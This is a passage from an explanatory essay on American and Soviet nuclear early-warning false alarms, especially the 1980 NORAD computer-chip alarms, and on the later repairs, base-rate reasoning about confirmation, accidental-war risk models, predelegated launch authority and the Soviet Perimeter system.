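| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2:27 | Its duty controller orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | The crews apparently receive the order to shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | The screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
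| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the data false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally declares that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |
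| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The alarm lasted about 33 minutes. The sources agree on the outline but differ on some details. Hart and Goldwater put the first false display at about 2:26, while NORAD's chronology gives 5:25, in a time zone that Podvig could not identify. Brown's memo leaves out the order to shut down the engines. Hart and Goldwater say the Pacific aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, but the chronology puts the take-off three minutes before the formal declaration. In both accounts, NORAD had already rejected the data when the aircraft took off. It then stayed up for several hours.

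Shortly after the first conference began, one screen showed something obviously wrong, 220 land-based missiles that had all already hit their targets. By then, according to Hart and Goldwater, every command post was convinced the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were receiving different figures.

NORAD tried to find the fault by running its computers as they had been on 3 June, and on the afternoon of 6 June the false missiles appeared again. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 of them, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the one in Maryland showed 2,020. The bomber crews started their engines again. This time consultations went no further than a missile display conference. NORAD formally declared that there was no attack about three and a half minutes after the first display, and the conference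 ended half a minute later, but Strategic Air Command stayed on alert until the seventeenth minute.

The sources disagree about this alarm too. The senators say it began at 3:38 p.m., while NORAD's chronology has 19:49, so the times differ in the minutes as well as the hour. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counts a threat assessment conference on 6 June. Hart and Goldwater do not, and a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), states that the alarm stayed below that level. GAO is probably wrong about the conference.

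Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip, but the evidence was not quite complete. If the messages stored each digit as four binary bits, a chip that wrongly set one bit would turn a 0 (0000) into a 2 (0010), but not into a 6 (0110) or a 9 (1001). Podvig points out that the official explanation does not account for the 9,000 missiles on 28 May or the 6 on 6 June. NORAD also could not make the suspected chip fail again in later tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside this finding when Brown reported it in July.

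### Started engines and an unnecessary conference

The bomber crews started their engines even though the sensors showed no attack. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of a missile attack, without waiting for confirmation from the sensors, a conference or NORAD. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive within minutes and might have destroyed the aircraft on the ground while he checked.

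As with the regional warnings to troops abroad, the low threshold was easier to defend because crews could switch the engines off again. Sending the bombers to attack would have needed further orders from senior civilian and military leaders. Hart and Goldwater called the start-up a "prudent step" for that reason. The argument is weaker for 6 June, when everyone knew that the system had been producing false missile warnings, and weaker still for the thirteen minutes that the alert continued after the conference ended. An alert can also worry the other side, which may not know that it is only a precaution.

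The threat assessment conference on 3 June is harder to explain, because NORAD had called the data false nine minutes earlier. The senators say the duty officer raised the level to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation much too generous. Although the decision was supposedly meant to calm things down, the higher level automatically triggered protective measures, and another command aircraft took off.

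One possible reason is that the duty officer wanted a formal ruling rather than another telephone assurance. Brown's memo records that he asked NORAD for an assessment when he raised the level, and the call ended three minutes after the formal answer came. But he could have got the same answer without the higher conference, since NORAD gave its ruling on 6 June in a missile display conference. The procedure covered how to respond to a growing threat, but it seems to have given officers much less help when a screen kept showing missiles that nobody believed were real.

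### The 3 a.m. phone call

The best-known story about these alarms may be linked to the wrong one. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, tells it in his memoirs as he heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with news that some 250 Soviet missiles were coming. Brzezinski told him to confirm the launch and check that Strategic Air Command was sending up its planes. Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. A minute before he meant to ring Carter, Odom called a third time and said the other warning systems showed no launches.

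Gates blames exercise tapes, which would date the alarm to 9 November 1979. The National Security Archive gave that date in 2012, as did Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). A nearly identical article by Kimball (2019), published by the Arms Control Association, dates the call to 3 June 1980. Notes by Odom that the National Security Archive published in 2020 make the later date more plausible. He wrote of the June conference, "I monitored the call last night – eerie", which means he was on the line at roughly the right hour.

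The numbers also fit June better. Like most of the false counts that month, 2,200 contains only 2s and 0s, while the Archive gives 1,400 missiles for November. Brzezinski's question about the bombers also makes more sense in June, when their crews were starting their engines. The "some 250" missiles in the first call do not match either alarm exactly. June is the better guess, but Gates was retelling Brzezinski's memory years later, and Brzezinski may have combined several of Odom's warnings.

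### Inquiries and repairs

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. They thought that the system as a whole had worked, because people recognised the machines' errors and prevented any irrevocable action. The timeline supports them on the danger of war, since no bomber even taxied. It gives less support to their praise for the people involved, given that a second conference was held and aircraft took off as a result.

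The senators noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts had realised that the data were wrong, and asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if false data had come first. An officer who has just spent half an hour on a false alarm may be slow to believe a real warning. The senators thought checklists would help in a crisis, but that it might be impossible to write one for every situation.

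The senators also recommended that the people who judge whether an attack is happening remain separate from those who respond to it. Some officials had considered putting the whole warning system under Strategic Air Command, which would have combined the two jobs. Everyone the senators consulted preferred to keep them apart, although there had been little formal study of the question. The events of June are some evidence for keeping them apart. The bomber command, with good reason, acted first, while the warning command, which had no bombers to save, rejected the data within minutes.

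The two inquiries disagreed about why NORAD's computers were so poor. Hart and Goldwater blamed the government's rules for buying computers, which they said were the same for missile warning as for payroll, and wanted an exemption. GAO found no evidence that these rules had caused the alarms or the delays. Buying the 427M system took 34 months, which was normal, but installing it and writing the software took so long that GAO expected the whole programme to last 155 months, against a typical 64. GAO blamed divided management, with eight contractors under four contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. It also blamed a 1970 order that made NORAD use standard military computers not designed for real-time work. GAO's explanation is more convincing than the senators', because the delay began after the purchase, which was the stage the rules governed.

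GAO blamed the false alarms on faulty procedures in 1979 and on inadequate software checks of outgoing messages in 1980. That weakness in the software explains the June alarms better than the failed chip alone. Cheap components eventually fail, and the network had no way to distinguish messages NORAD meant to send from those a broken part had altered.

Most of the repairs dealt with that weakness. NORAD stopped testing its lines with blank attack warnings and instead sent messages that had no space for a missile count. It installed a display that showed its own staff what the other command posts were receiving, and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning was going out. Engineers also added a mathematical check, called a cyclic redundancy check, to the messages. In a much simplified version, the computer divides the missile count by 7 and sends the remainder with the message. A count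 of 000 leaves a remainder of 0. If a faulty chip then changes the count to 200, the remainder should be 4, but the message still carries the 0, and the mismatch shows that the message has been altered. The check catches such an error only if the computer calculates the remainder before the message passes through the faulty part.

Other changes added human checks between the computer's warning and the response. According to GAO, NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning, which the system had sent automatically in 1979. The command posts kept a voice line open to identify false displays quickly. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with the direct data from the sensors before alerting the crews. These checks made false alarms less likely to spread, but would also have delayed the response to a real attack.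 The direct lines from the satellites and coastal radars reduced that delay because they did not pass through NORAD.

The larger problems lasted longer. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that the warning system still used incompatible computers, and that its main command centre had still not received the uninterruptible power supply GAO had asked for before the alarms.

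After the alarm of 6 June, Brown called the situation "very serious" and worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. In July he warned Carter that, despite the repairs, an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert, so the country would have to go on relying on the people in the system. He also told Carter that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action. A few alarms that ended well could not prove that, and the political scientist Scott Sagan later argued that the same errors might have been much more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. The American safeguards also could not control the Soviet response. When reporters asked a defence official whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, he said he hoped that they had the same safeguards.

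## How often alarms were false, and what a second source is worth

In 1979 and 1980, American officers held conferences about possible missile launches several times a day, nearly always because a sensor had detected something real. NORAD's own computers rarely produced false data. The danger of a false alarm depended on how often such alarms occurred and how good a second source the officers had for checking them.

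### Counting the conferences

Hart and Goldwater report that the command posts held 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979, and another 78 to evaluate launches that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 to evaluate possible threats. Podvig's summary on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces puts the total at 1,500 to 2,000 a year, which fits 1979 but is much too low for 1980. In both periods, fewer than one conference in twenty concerned a possible threat.

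The number of serious conferences varied widely. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses yearly counts from 1977 to 1983 that range from 43 to 255. These seem to be counts of the possibly threatening conferences, since one of them is 78. More conferences did not necessarily mean a worse system. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, explains that the newer sensors were more sensitive and needed testing, that the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference.

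Most of these conferences did not involve false alarms, because nobody had reported an attack. The satellites detect heat resembling a Soviet missile's, and other things in the atmosphere or on the ground can produce a similar signal. Officers also held routine conferences when they moved or reconfigured a sensor. Many launches were real, however. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter of 50 to 60 Soviet test launches, apparently the yearly number, which duty officers quickly dismissed because the missiles were usually heading somewhere harmless.

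Occasionally a test looked more dangerous. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, for training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected a launch. Officers called a threat assessment conference and then ended it, correctly judging that the launch was not an attack.

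False data are a different problem because there is no launch to assess. NORAD told the senators that its computers or communications equipment sent false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of this before June 1980. The estimate covers random failures and seems to leave out mistakes during tests. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), on 5 March 1980 the computer at a new West Coast radar, not yet in service, treated a simulated target as real. The next day an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position and sent test data from a satellite station as real. NORAD called a display conference both times, and no forces reacted.

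After the alarm of November 1979, Brown told Carter that it could not happen again. Within four months, test data had entered the live system twice more, by other routes. Including the November alarm and the three false displays that NORAD blamed on the faulty chip in 1980, there were six known cases of false data in seven months.

Few of these events reached a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater list four for 1979 and 1980. The Soviet training launch and a falling rocket body caused one each, and false data caused the other two. False data caused a tiny share of all the warnings but half of the most serious ones, although four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

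### The chance that an alarm is real

Even a very good warning system will mostly produce false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, as an illustration, that an attack comes once in 1,000 years on average, and that the warning system detects 99% of attacks but also produces three serious false alarms a year. Over 100,000 years, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and produce 300,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 3,000 would be real. People who defend computer networks have the same problem with far more alerts.

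A second system that also detects 99% of attacks and wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 1,000 would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and 300 of the false ones. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real would then be 98 out of 398, or about 25%. This is a large improvement, but most confirmed alarms would still be false.

That result depends on the two systems failing for different reasons. If they share a source of error, such as a computer that processes the data from both, the second system might confirm 5% of false alarms. It would then wrongly confirm 15,000 alarms, and the chance that a confirmed alarm is real would drop below 1%.

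An attack is more likely in a crisis. If the rate rises to one attack in ten years and nothing else changes, the two independent systems would confirm 9,801 real attacks over the same period, and still 300 false alarms. A confirmed alarm would then have about a 97% chance of being real.

| Evidence | One attack in 1,000 years | One attack in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| One system reports an attack | 0.03% | 3% |
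| A second, independent system confirms it | 25% | 97% |
| A second system with a shared fault confirms it | 0.6% | 40% |

Independence matters more than the number of sources. If the shared fault would also mislead a third and a fourth system, adding them would not remove any of the 15,000 false confirmations. A third system that was independent of the first two, and wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in 1,000, would leave 15. The chance that a confirmed alarm was a real attack would then rise from under 1% to about 87%, even in calm times.

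The crisis column is more troubling because the sensor reports are the same as in the calm column. The columns differ only in how likely an attack was before the alarm, which leaders have to judge because nobody can measure it. A leader who wrongly believes that the enemy is about to strike would be 97% sure that a confirmed alarm was real, when the right figure is only 25%. Andropov's fear of a surprise attack in 1983 could have had this effect if a second source had confirmed the alarm and it had reached him. Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely, so he needed much less evidence to dismiss the alarm.

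### What counted as confirmation

Hart and Goldwater call the American rule of checking infrared satellites against radar a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the warning system. The two sensors are close to the independent pair in the calculation, because sunlight on a cloud does not produce a radar echo and the moon does not look like a rocket's exhaust to an infrared satellite. But the rule applies only to the sensors, and a fault later in the system can still put false missiles on a screen, as the chip did in 1980.

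The rule was also weaker in a crisis. In an online appendix, Barrett and colleagues cite Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD decided it had high confidence in a warning. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, which included the general level of tension, and any two of the three were enough. When tension was high, a single sensor could therefore produce a high-confidence warning.

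Tension should affect the assessment, but the illustration suggests that this formula gave it too much weight. Raising the assumed rate of attacks from one in 1,000 years to one in ten years multiplies the odds of a real attack by 100, while confirmation from an independent second sensor multiplies them by 990. In a crisis with a warning from only one sensor, the chance of an attack was still only 3%. It would reach 50% only if attacks were about as frequent as false alarms, at one every four months. A leader might believe that in the worst days of a crisis, but the decision would then rest mainly on that belief and much less on the sensor.

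Blair also reported that NORAD worried about saboteurs and, in a nuclear crisis, would count an unexplained sensor failure as a positive sign of attack. An enemy might well begin by blinding the radars, but this rule meant that a power cut at one site could have corroborated a false alarm from another. In a crisis, Soviet and Russian procedures seem to have allowed something similar. The system could report a missile attack on radar data alone, although the criteria for identifying a target might then be somewhat stricter.

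China is now building a system of this kind. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Jamestown Foundation), judge that it probably does not require two different kinds of sensor to agree. They think China prefers technical solutions to political or regulatory safeguards that might slow its response. They point to Chinese interest in fusing data from different sensors and to optimism that artificial intelligence can tell real alarms from false ones. Fusion may well improve detection, but if officers see only the combined result, an error in the fusion software affects everything they see, and they can no longer compare the satellite with the radar for themselves.

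### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation for such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that nobody has time to work out what is wrong. A university is complex, but if two departments make conflicting plans, people usually have weeks to sort it out. Operators at a nuclear plant may have only minutes. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they follow from the design of the system, not because they happen often.

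More safeguards do not necessarily help, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. NORAD's test messages, for example, were meant to show that the lines worked, but Podvig writes that they "introduced a new point of failure".

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm, which was meant to protect the weapons. The alarm also rang at other bases in the region, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the one that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had good reason that week to believe that war had begun, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them before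 they took off.

Sagan also argued that because military commands have reputations and budgets to protect, they may hide or play down errors instead of learning from them. Petrov's reprimand fits this argument. The missing records of NORAD's computer errors fit it less clearly, since perhaps nobody thought the errors worth recording.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, had reached a more hopeful view by studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. The researchers credited leaders who put safety first, backup equipment and people, and constant training in which staff report their mistakes. Supporters of this high-reliability view can also point to NORAD, where officers practised with warnings every day and could compare independent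 sources. Engineers there also repaired the faults after the 1980 alarms.

In 1980 Brown went further, telling Carter that the automated parts of the system might occasionally produce misleading warnings, but that he was confident the human safeguards would catch every false alert. He wrote that the right people had recognised the June data as false within two or three minutes. He also pointed out that starting the bombers' engines was a much smaller step than the practice in the 1950s and 1960s of flying some bombers with nuclear weapons on board.

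Brown's comparison also supports Perrow. Keeping the bombers on the ground removed the risk of crashing with a nuclear weapon, but it coupled the force more tightly to the warning system. The bombers' survival now depended on a timely warning, so their crews had to respond to any sign of a missile.

Perrow and Sagan better explain why false data kept arriving by new routes, while the high-reliability researchers better explain why it had so few consequences. They disagree mainly over whether the same safeguards would hold when officers had less time and expected an attack. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 cannot settle that, because they came outside a direct nuclear crisis. Brown was confident that people would catch every false alert, but his evidence fell well short of showing that. According to Podvig, Soviet designers had a similarly ambitious goal, which was to make an unauthorised launch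 about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but engineers can calculate such a probability only for the failures they have thought of.

### Models of accidental war

Several researchers have tried to estimate the risk of accidental nuclear war. Marsh describes an early model by Bereanu in which an American alarm triggers an American launch, which sets off the Soviet warning system and then a Soviet launch. In another model, by Sennott and Crissey, war begins whenever officers take too long to resolve a false alarm. Marsh objects that both models leave out the people who decide. She also thinks Sennott and Crissey inflated the number of false alarms by counting every conference about a possible threat. She concluded that accidental war was not very probable under a policy she called launch under attack, but significantly more likely under launch on warning.

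Barrett and colleagues built a more detailed model, in which false alarms arrive at random, at the rates seen from 1977 to 1983. They then estimate the chance of each further failure that a war would require. In calm times, two kinds of sensor must seem to show an attack, officers must bring the warning to the country's leader, and the leader must decide to launch. In a crisis, a warning from only one kind of sensor is also enough if officers cannot resolve it in time. The researchers assume that a crisis most likely occurs once in 50 years and lasts between 13 and 30 days.

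The chance that a warning is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average time officers need to resolve one. The most likely value of *y* in the model is 3.5 minutes. If the missiles were land-based, American leaders in a crisis would have about 20 minutes to decide, and only 0.3% of warnings would remain unresolved by then. If the missiles came from submarines, they would have about 3 minutes, and about 40% would remain unresolved. Russian leaders would have practically no time if the missiles came from a submarine near their coast.

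In a preprint of their article, Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance of an accidental war between the United States and Russia at 2% a year on average, with a median of 0.9%. Their 90% range runs from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold spread. If they assume that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3%. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the original median would fall by two-thirds, also to 0.3%. The estimate of that proportional drop is probably more reliable than either median, because many of the doubtful assumptions affect both.

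The weakest assumption is about whether the leader would launch. No leader has ever launched on a false alarm, and Barrett and colleagues found only one case in which a leader had considered it, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Podvig doubts that even this case happened as people tell it. Barrett and colleagues use it to derive a probability for calm times that averages one in three. For a crisis they had no cases, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two. Both figures reflect a lack of data, and they push the estimate up.

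Barrett and colleagues also treat Soviet and Russian procedures as roughly equivalent to American ones. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions, the Soviet half of the risk was much smaller than the model's estimate. But the researchers warn that the model leaves out many possible failures and may underestimate the total risk.

Barrett and colleagues compare their result with an estimate by the engineer Martin Hellman, who put the yearly chance that deterrence fails for any reason at around 1%. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Hellman's number also covers deliberate war. The two estimates are also not independent, since Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman.

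### What decades without a war show

Barrett and colleagues also checked their estimate against history. If the chance of accidental war had been 8% a year, the probability of avoiding one for the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 would have been about 5%, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high. The probability would have been 47% at 2% a year, 72% at 0.9% and over 99% at 0.02%. The absence of accidental war is unsurprising at all three of these lower rates, so the record cannot show which is closest to the truth. Extending the period to 2026 lowers the upper limit on the annual risk only from about 8% to 6%.

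The number of alarms that ended safely is also weak evidence of how likely a launch was. None of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 led to a launch, but if each had carried a 50% chance of one, all four would still have ended safely about one time in sixteen. Nobody believes the chance was anywhere near that high, because of what officers did during the alarms. In the two caused by false data, they checked the sensors and found no missiles. In the other two, the sensors had detected something real, and the officers judged that it was not an attack.

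In the model by Barrett and colleagues, halving the rate of false alarms reduces the estimated risk by less than half. The model treats each alarm that officers dismissed as evidence that they would dismiss the next one, so fewer past alarms mean less of that evidence. This is reasonable as statistics, but it would be a poor argument for tolerating false alarms, because people who dismissed alarms in calm times might not do so in a crisis.

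The public record is thinnest for crises. Barrett and colleagues count the Cuban Missile Crisis as the main one, and it took place before the satellites and computers of 1980 existed. Even for calm periods, the record largely stops in the 1980s. They knew of no later American false alarms, but they note that NORAD has released no figures since the middle of that decade, so there may have been later alarms that were never made public.

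## Authority granted before the attack

In every alarm described so far, the country's leaders were alive and within reach of a telephone. Planners also had to prepare for a real attack that killed the leaders or cut their communications before they could give an order. Blair (2014) describes a series of declassified American studies of this danger, known as decapitation, which all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the country's political and military leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. Feaver and Geers quote a 1978 Pentagon study which found that, once missiles were on the way, a president in Washington could command the forces until he was killed or try to escape, "but not both".

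An enemy who thinks decapitation would work has a reason to strike first. A government can weaken that reason by settling in advance how the country will retaliate without its leaders. The United States gave conditional authority to senior officers. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter. Blair writes that delegation was "anathema" to the Soviet Union's centralised political culture.

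### Always, never and civilian control

Feaver and Geers describe three demands that American leaders made of nuclear weapons. The weapons had to work whenever ordered, even after a surprise attack. They could never go off by accident or without authorization. They also had to stay under tighter civilian control than any other weapon.

These demands conflict. Suppose a warhead has a coded lock and only the president has the code. A rogue officer cannot use the weapon, but neither can anyone else once the president is dead. If the president gives a general the code in advance, the weapon can still be used after the president's death, but the lock no longer protects against that general.

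Feaver and Geers think predelegation is better than the alternatives. The legal line of succession runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet. An attack could kill many of these people at once, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. Passing command down the military ranks would be faster, but its legal basis is doubtful. If communications kept failing and returning, several people might also believe they were in charge. With predelegation, the president's own orders make the response legal, and he can set the conditions as narrowly as he likes. It is also almost free, whereas a communications network that could survive any attack would be hugely expensive.

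The drawback is that the officer may have nobody to ask, so he must already have everything needed to issue a valid order. He could then make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below him. Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off, which would have meant starting a nuclear war on his own interpretation of a warning.

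Narang (2019) argues in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that every nuclear state eventually gives the people who hold its weapons the ability to use them, and that states differ mainly in when they do so. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) Even in peacetime, a British missile submarine carries everything its crew needs for a launch, along with a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister. Narang thinks Pakistan keeps tight central control in peacetime but would loosen it early in a war, before Indian attacks could cut its communications. China seemed willing to wait until a nuclear strike had hit it before giving up central control. The China example may be out of date, given the early-warning counterstrike posture that Richter and Tom describe.

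### Eisenhower's instructions

President Eisenhower first granted advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s, for air defence, where Feaver and Geers think the case was strongest. Missiles meant to destroy a bomber are useful only for the short time the bomber is in range. They would also explode mainly over the United States or Canada, so one fired by mistake would be less likely to start a war than a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.

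In May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader grant of authority. The National Security Archive's *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001) describes the orders that followed, which authorised the heads of Strategic Air Command and of the European and Atlantic commands, among others, to use nuclear weapons if there was no time or no way to reach the president. The orders covered attacks including a nuclear strike on the United States, missiles fired at it from a submarine, and a major assault on large American forces abroad. The authority lapsed as soon as the commander could communicate with the president or his successor again.

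The orders for forces abroad mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Soviet tanks had overrun the American army in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war himself.

Eisenhower worried about this power and repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume it "through accident or misinformation". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to no one else. The secrecy was partly diplomatic. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the instructions to leak and feared that allies might then restrict American nuclear weapons or even expel American forces.

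The orders for retaliation had some protection against false alarms. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reproduces the orders for Strategic Air Command. They applied when a nuclear attack on the United States had "in fact occurred", as authenticated by procedures the president had approved, and the commander could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required that commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. Under these terms, false missiles on a warning screen, as in 1979, should not have been enough to authorize retaliation. But the published texts have many gaps, and when the National Security Archive obtained the main instructions in 2001, the Defense Department apparently still objected to releasing some passages because they related to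 current war plans.

### The 1968 revision

By 1964 the instructions had the code name Furtherance. On 14 October 1968 the defence secretary, Clark Clifford, told President Johnson that they called for "a full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack came and the president was dead or missing (National Security Archive, *Notes of the Meeting*, 1968).

The orders made no exception for a small or accidental attack, and they called for retaliation against both countries whichever one was responsible. If a single Soviet missile had gone off course and killed the president, officers following these orders would have devastated the Soviet Union and China, even though the strike was an accident and China had no part in it.

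Clifford recommended three changes. Commanders could strike one country without striking the other and keep the response limited. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. They would also receive two documents instead of one, the second summarising American agreements with other countries about nuclear weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the existing orders, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

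The old orders show that predelegation can fail even when every officer obeys, because the instructions had to be written years ahead for a situation nobody could foresee in detail. More flexible orders reduce this risk but weaken civilian control by leaving more of the decision to generals. The 1968 orders also passed authority further down if the most important commanders were themselves out of reach. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (2012) notes that the records do not explain what a "limited response" meant or why the change took until 1968.

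It is unclear how long the predelegation from the 1950s lasted. Feaver and Geers write that the United States reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of it. Blair wrote in 1993 that versions of it had lasted until at least the mid-1980s and were presumably still in effect. Both accounts could be right if the government revoked only part of it or never carried out the plan. It is not publicly known whether any of it survives, and the government may have replaced it with plans to keep enough of the president's legal successors alive.

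### Perimeter

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described Perimeter from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. American officials confirmed key details. Combined with Podvig's later account, it gives this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leadership issues the preliminary command, and the General Staff sends a message to a radio bunker outside Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
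2. Equipment at the bunker checks for nuclear explosions and for a break in communications with the General Staff. The leadership must also be out of contact.
3. If all the conditions hold, a small crew in the bunker can send a launch order through a buried radio antenna.
4. The order goes to special rockets up to 600 miles away. These carry radio transmitters, and they launch automatically.
5. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order. Nuclear missiles below receive it and launch without any action by their local crews.

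The Soviet military tested the last steps on 13 November 1984. A command rocket took off from Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia, and passed a launch order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, which came 40 minutes apart and at first seemed unremarkable.

The United States, like the Soviet Union, had a system for sending orders by rocket, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*. Writers disagree about Perimeter's third step. Many have called the system fully automatic, and Blair wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads "automatically", but he also mentioned a small team that had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". The National Security Archive calls it "semi-automatic". The Center for Arms Control and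 Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, summarises a *Wired* article in which the decision falls to a single man in the bunker with a launch button.

Podvig has the best evidence that the system was not fully automated. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a dangerous period after warning the other side. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way. Podvig concludes that someone would still have had to assess the situation, although he does not know how much freedom the crew had.

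The crew may have been a weak safeguard. Petrov had a telephone and several reasons beyond the data to doubt his computer, but the officers in the bunker would get the power to launch only after losing contact with everyone who might tell them the instruments were wrong.

### Patience and its price

Two of *Wired*'s sources argued that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. One was Valery Yarynich, whom IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* identifies as a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces and General Staff. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes the *Wired* article's claim that the Soviets "built a system to deter themselves". A leader who receives a doubtful warning and expects to die within minutes may feel he has to fire at once. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed, he can activate Perimeter and wait.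 If the alarm is false, there will be no explosions to trigger a launch.

This argument holds even if the enemy does not know about Perimeter. The system could have deterred an American attack only if the Americans had known about it, and Moscow kept it secret.

But Perimeter also moved some of the danger to its own sensors. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was unknowable but clearly increased in a crisis, when the leadership would activate the system. The two main checks are also less independent than they appear. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, whether from an accident, a terrorist bomb or a stray missile, could both set off the explosion sensors and cut off the General Staff. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single detonation, but in this case they would not be there to decide.

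Perimeter was probably still safer than launching on warning. The false alarms of 1983 and 1995 would not have met its conditions, because there were no explosions. The remaining risk came from a real explosion that was not part of an attack, or from several faults at once during a crisis.

Perimeter may still be in service. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a report by the news agency Interfax with the headline that Perimeter "has been modernized". The report is based on an interview with a former chief of staff of the missile forces.

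### Launching early or waiting

Launch on warning deals with decapitation by launching missiles before the enemy's warheads land. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) traces the American policy to fears in the 1970s that thousands of Soviet warheads could destroy the country's missiles in their silos. The paper calls the policy launch under attack, but the version it describes allows a launch on sensor data alone. The policy's supporters want an enemy to expect that its warheads will hit empty silos. Blair, however, thinks that once the option entered American war plans in the late 1970s, it weakened the older safeguard of confirming that a nuclear attack was under way or had already happened.

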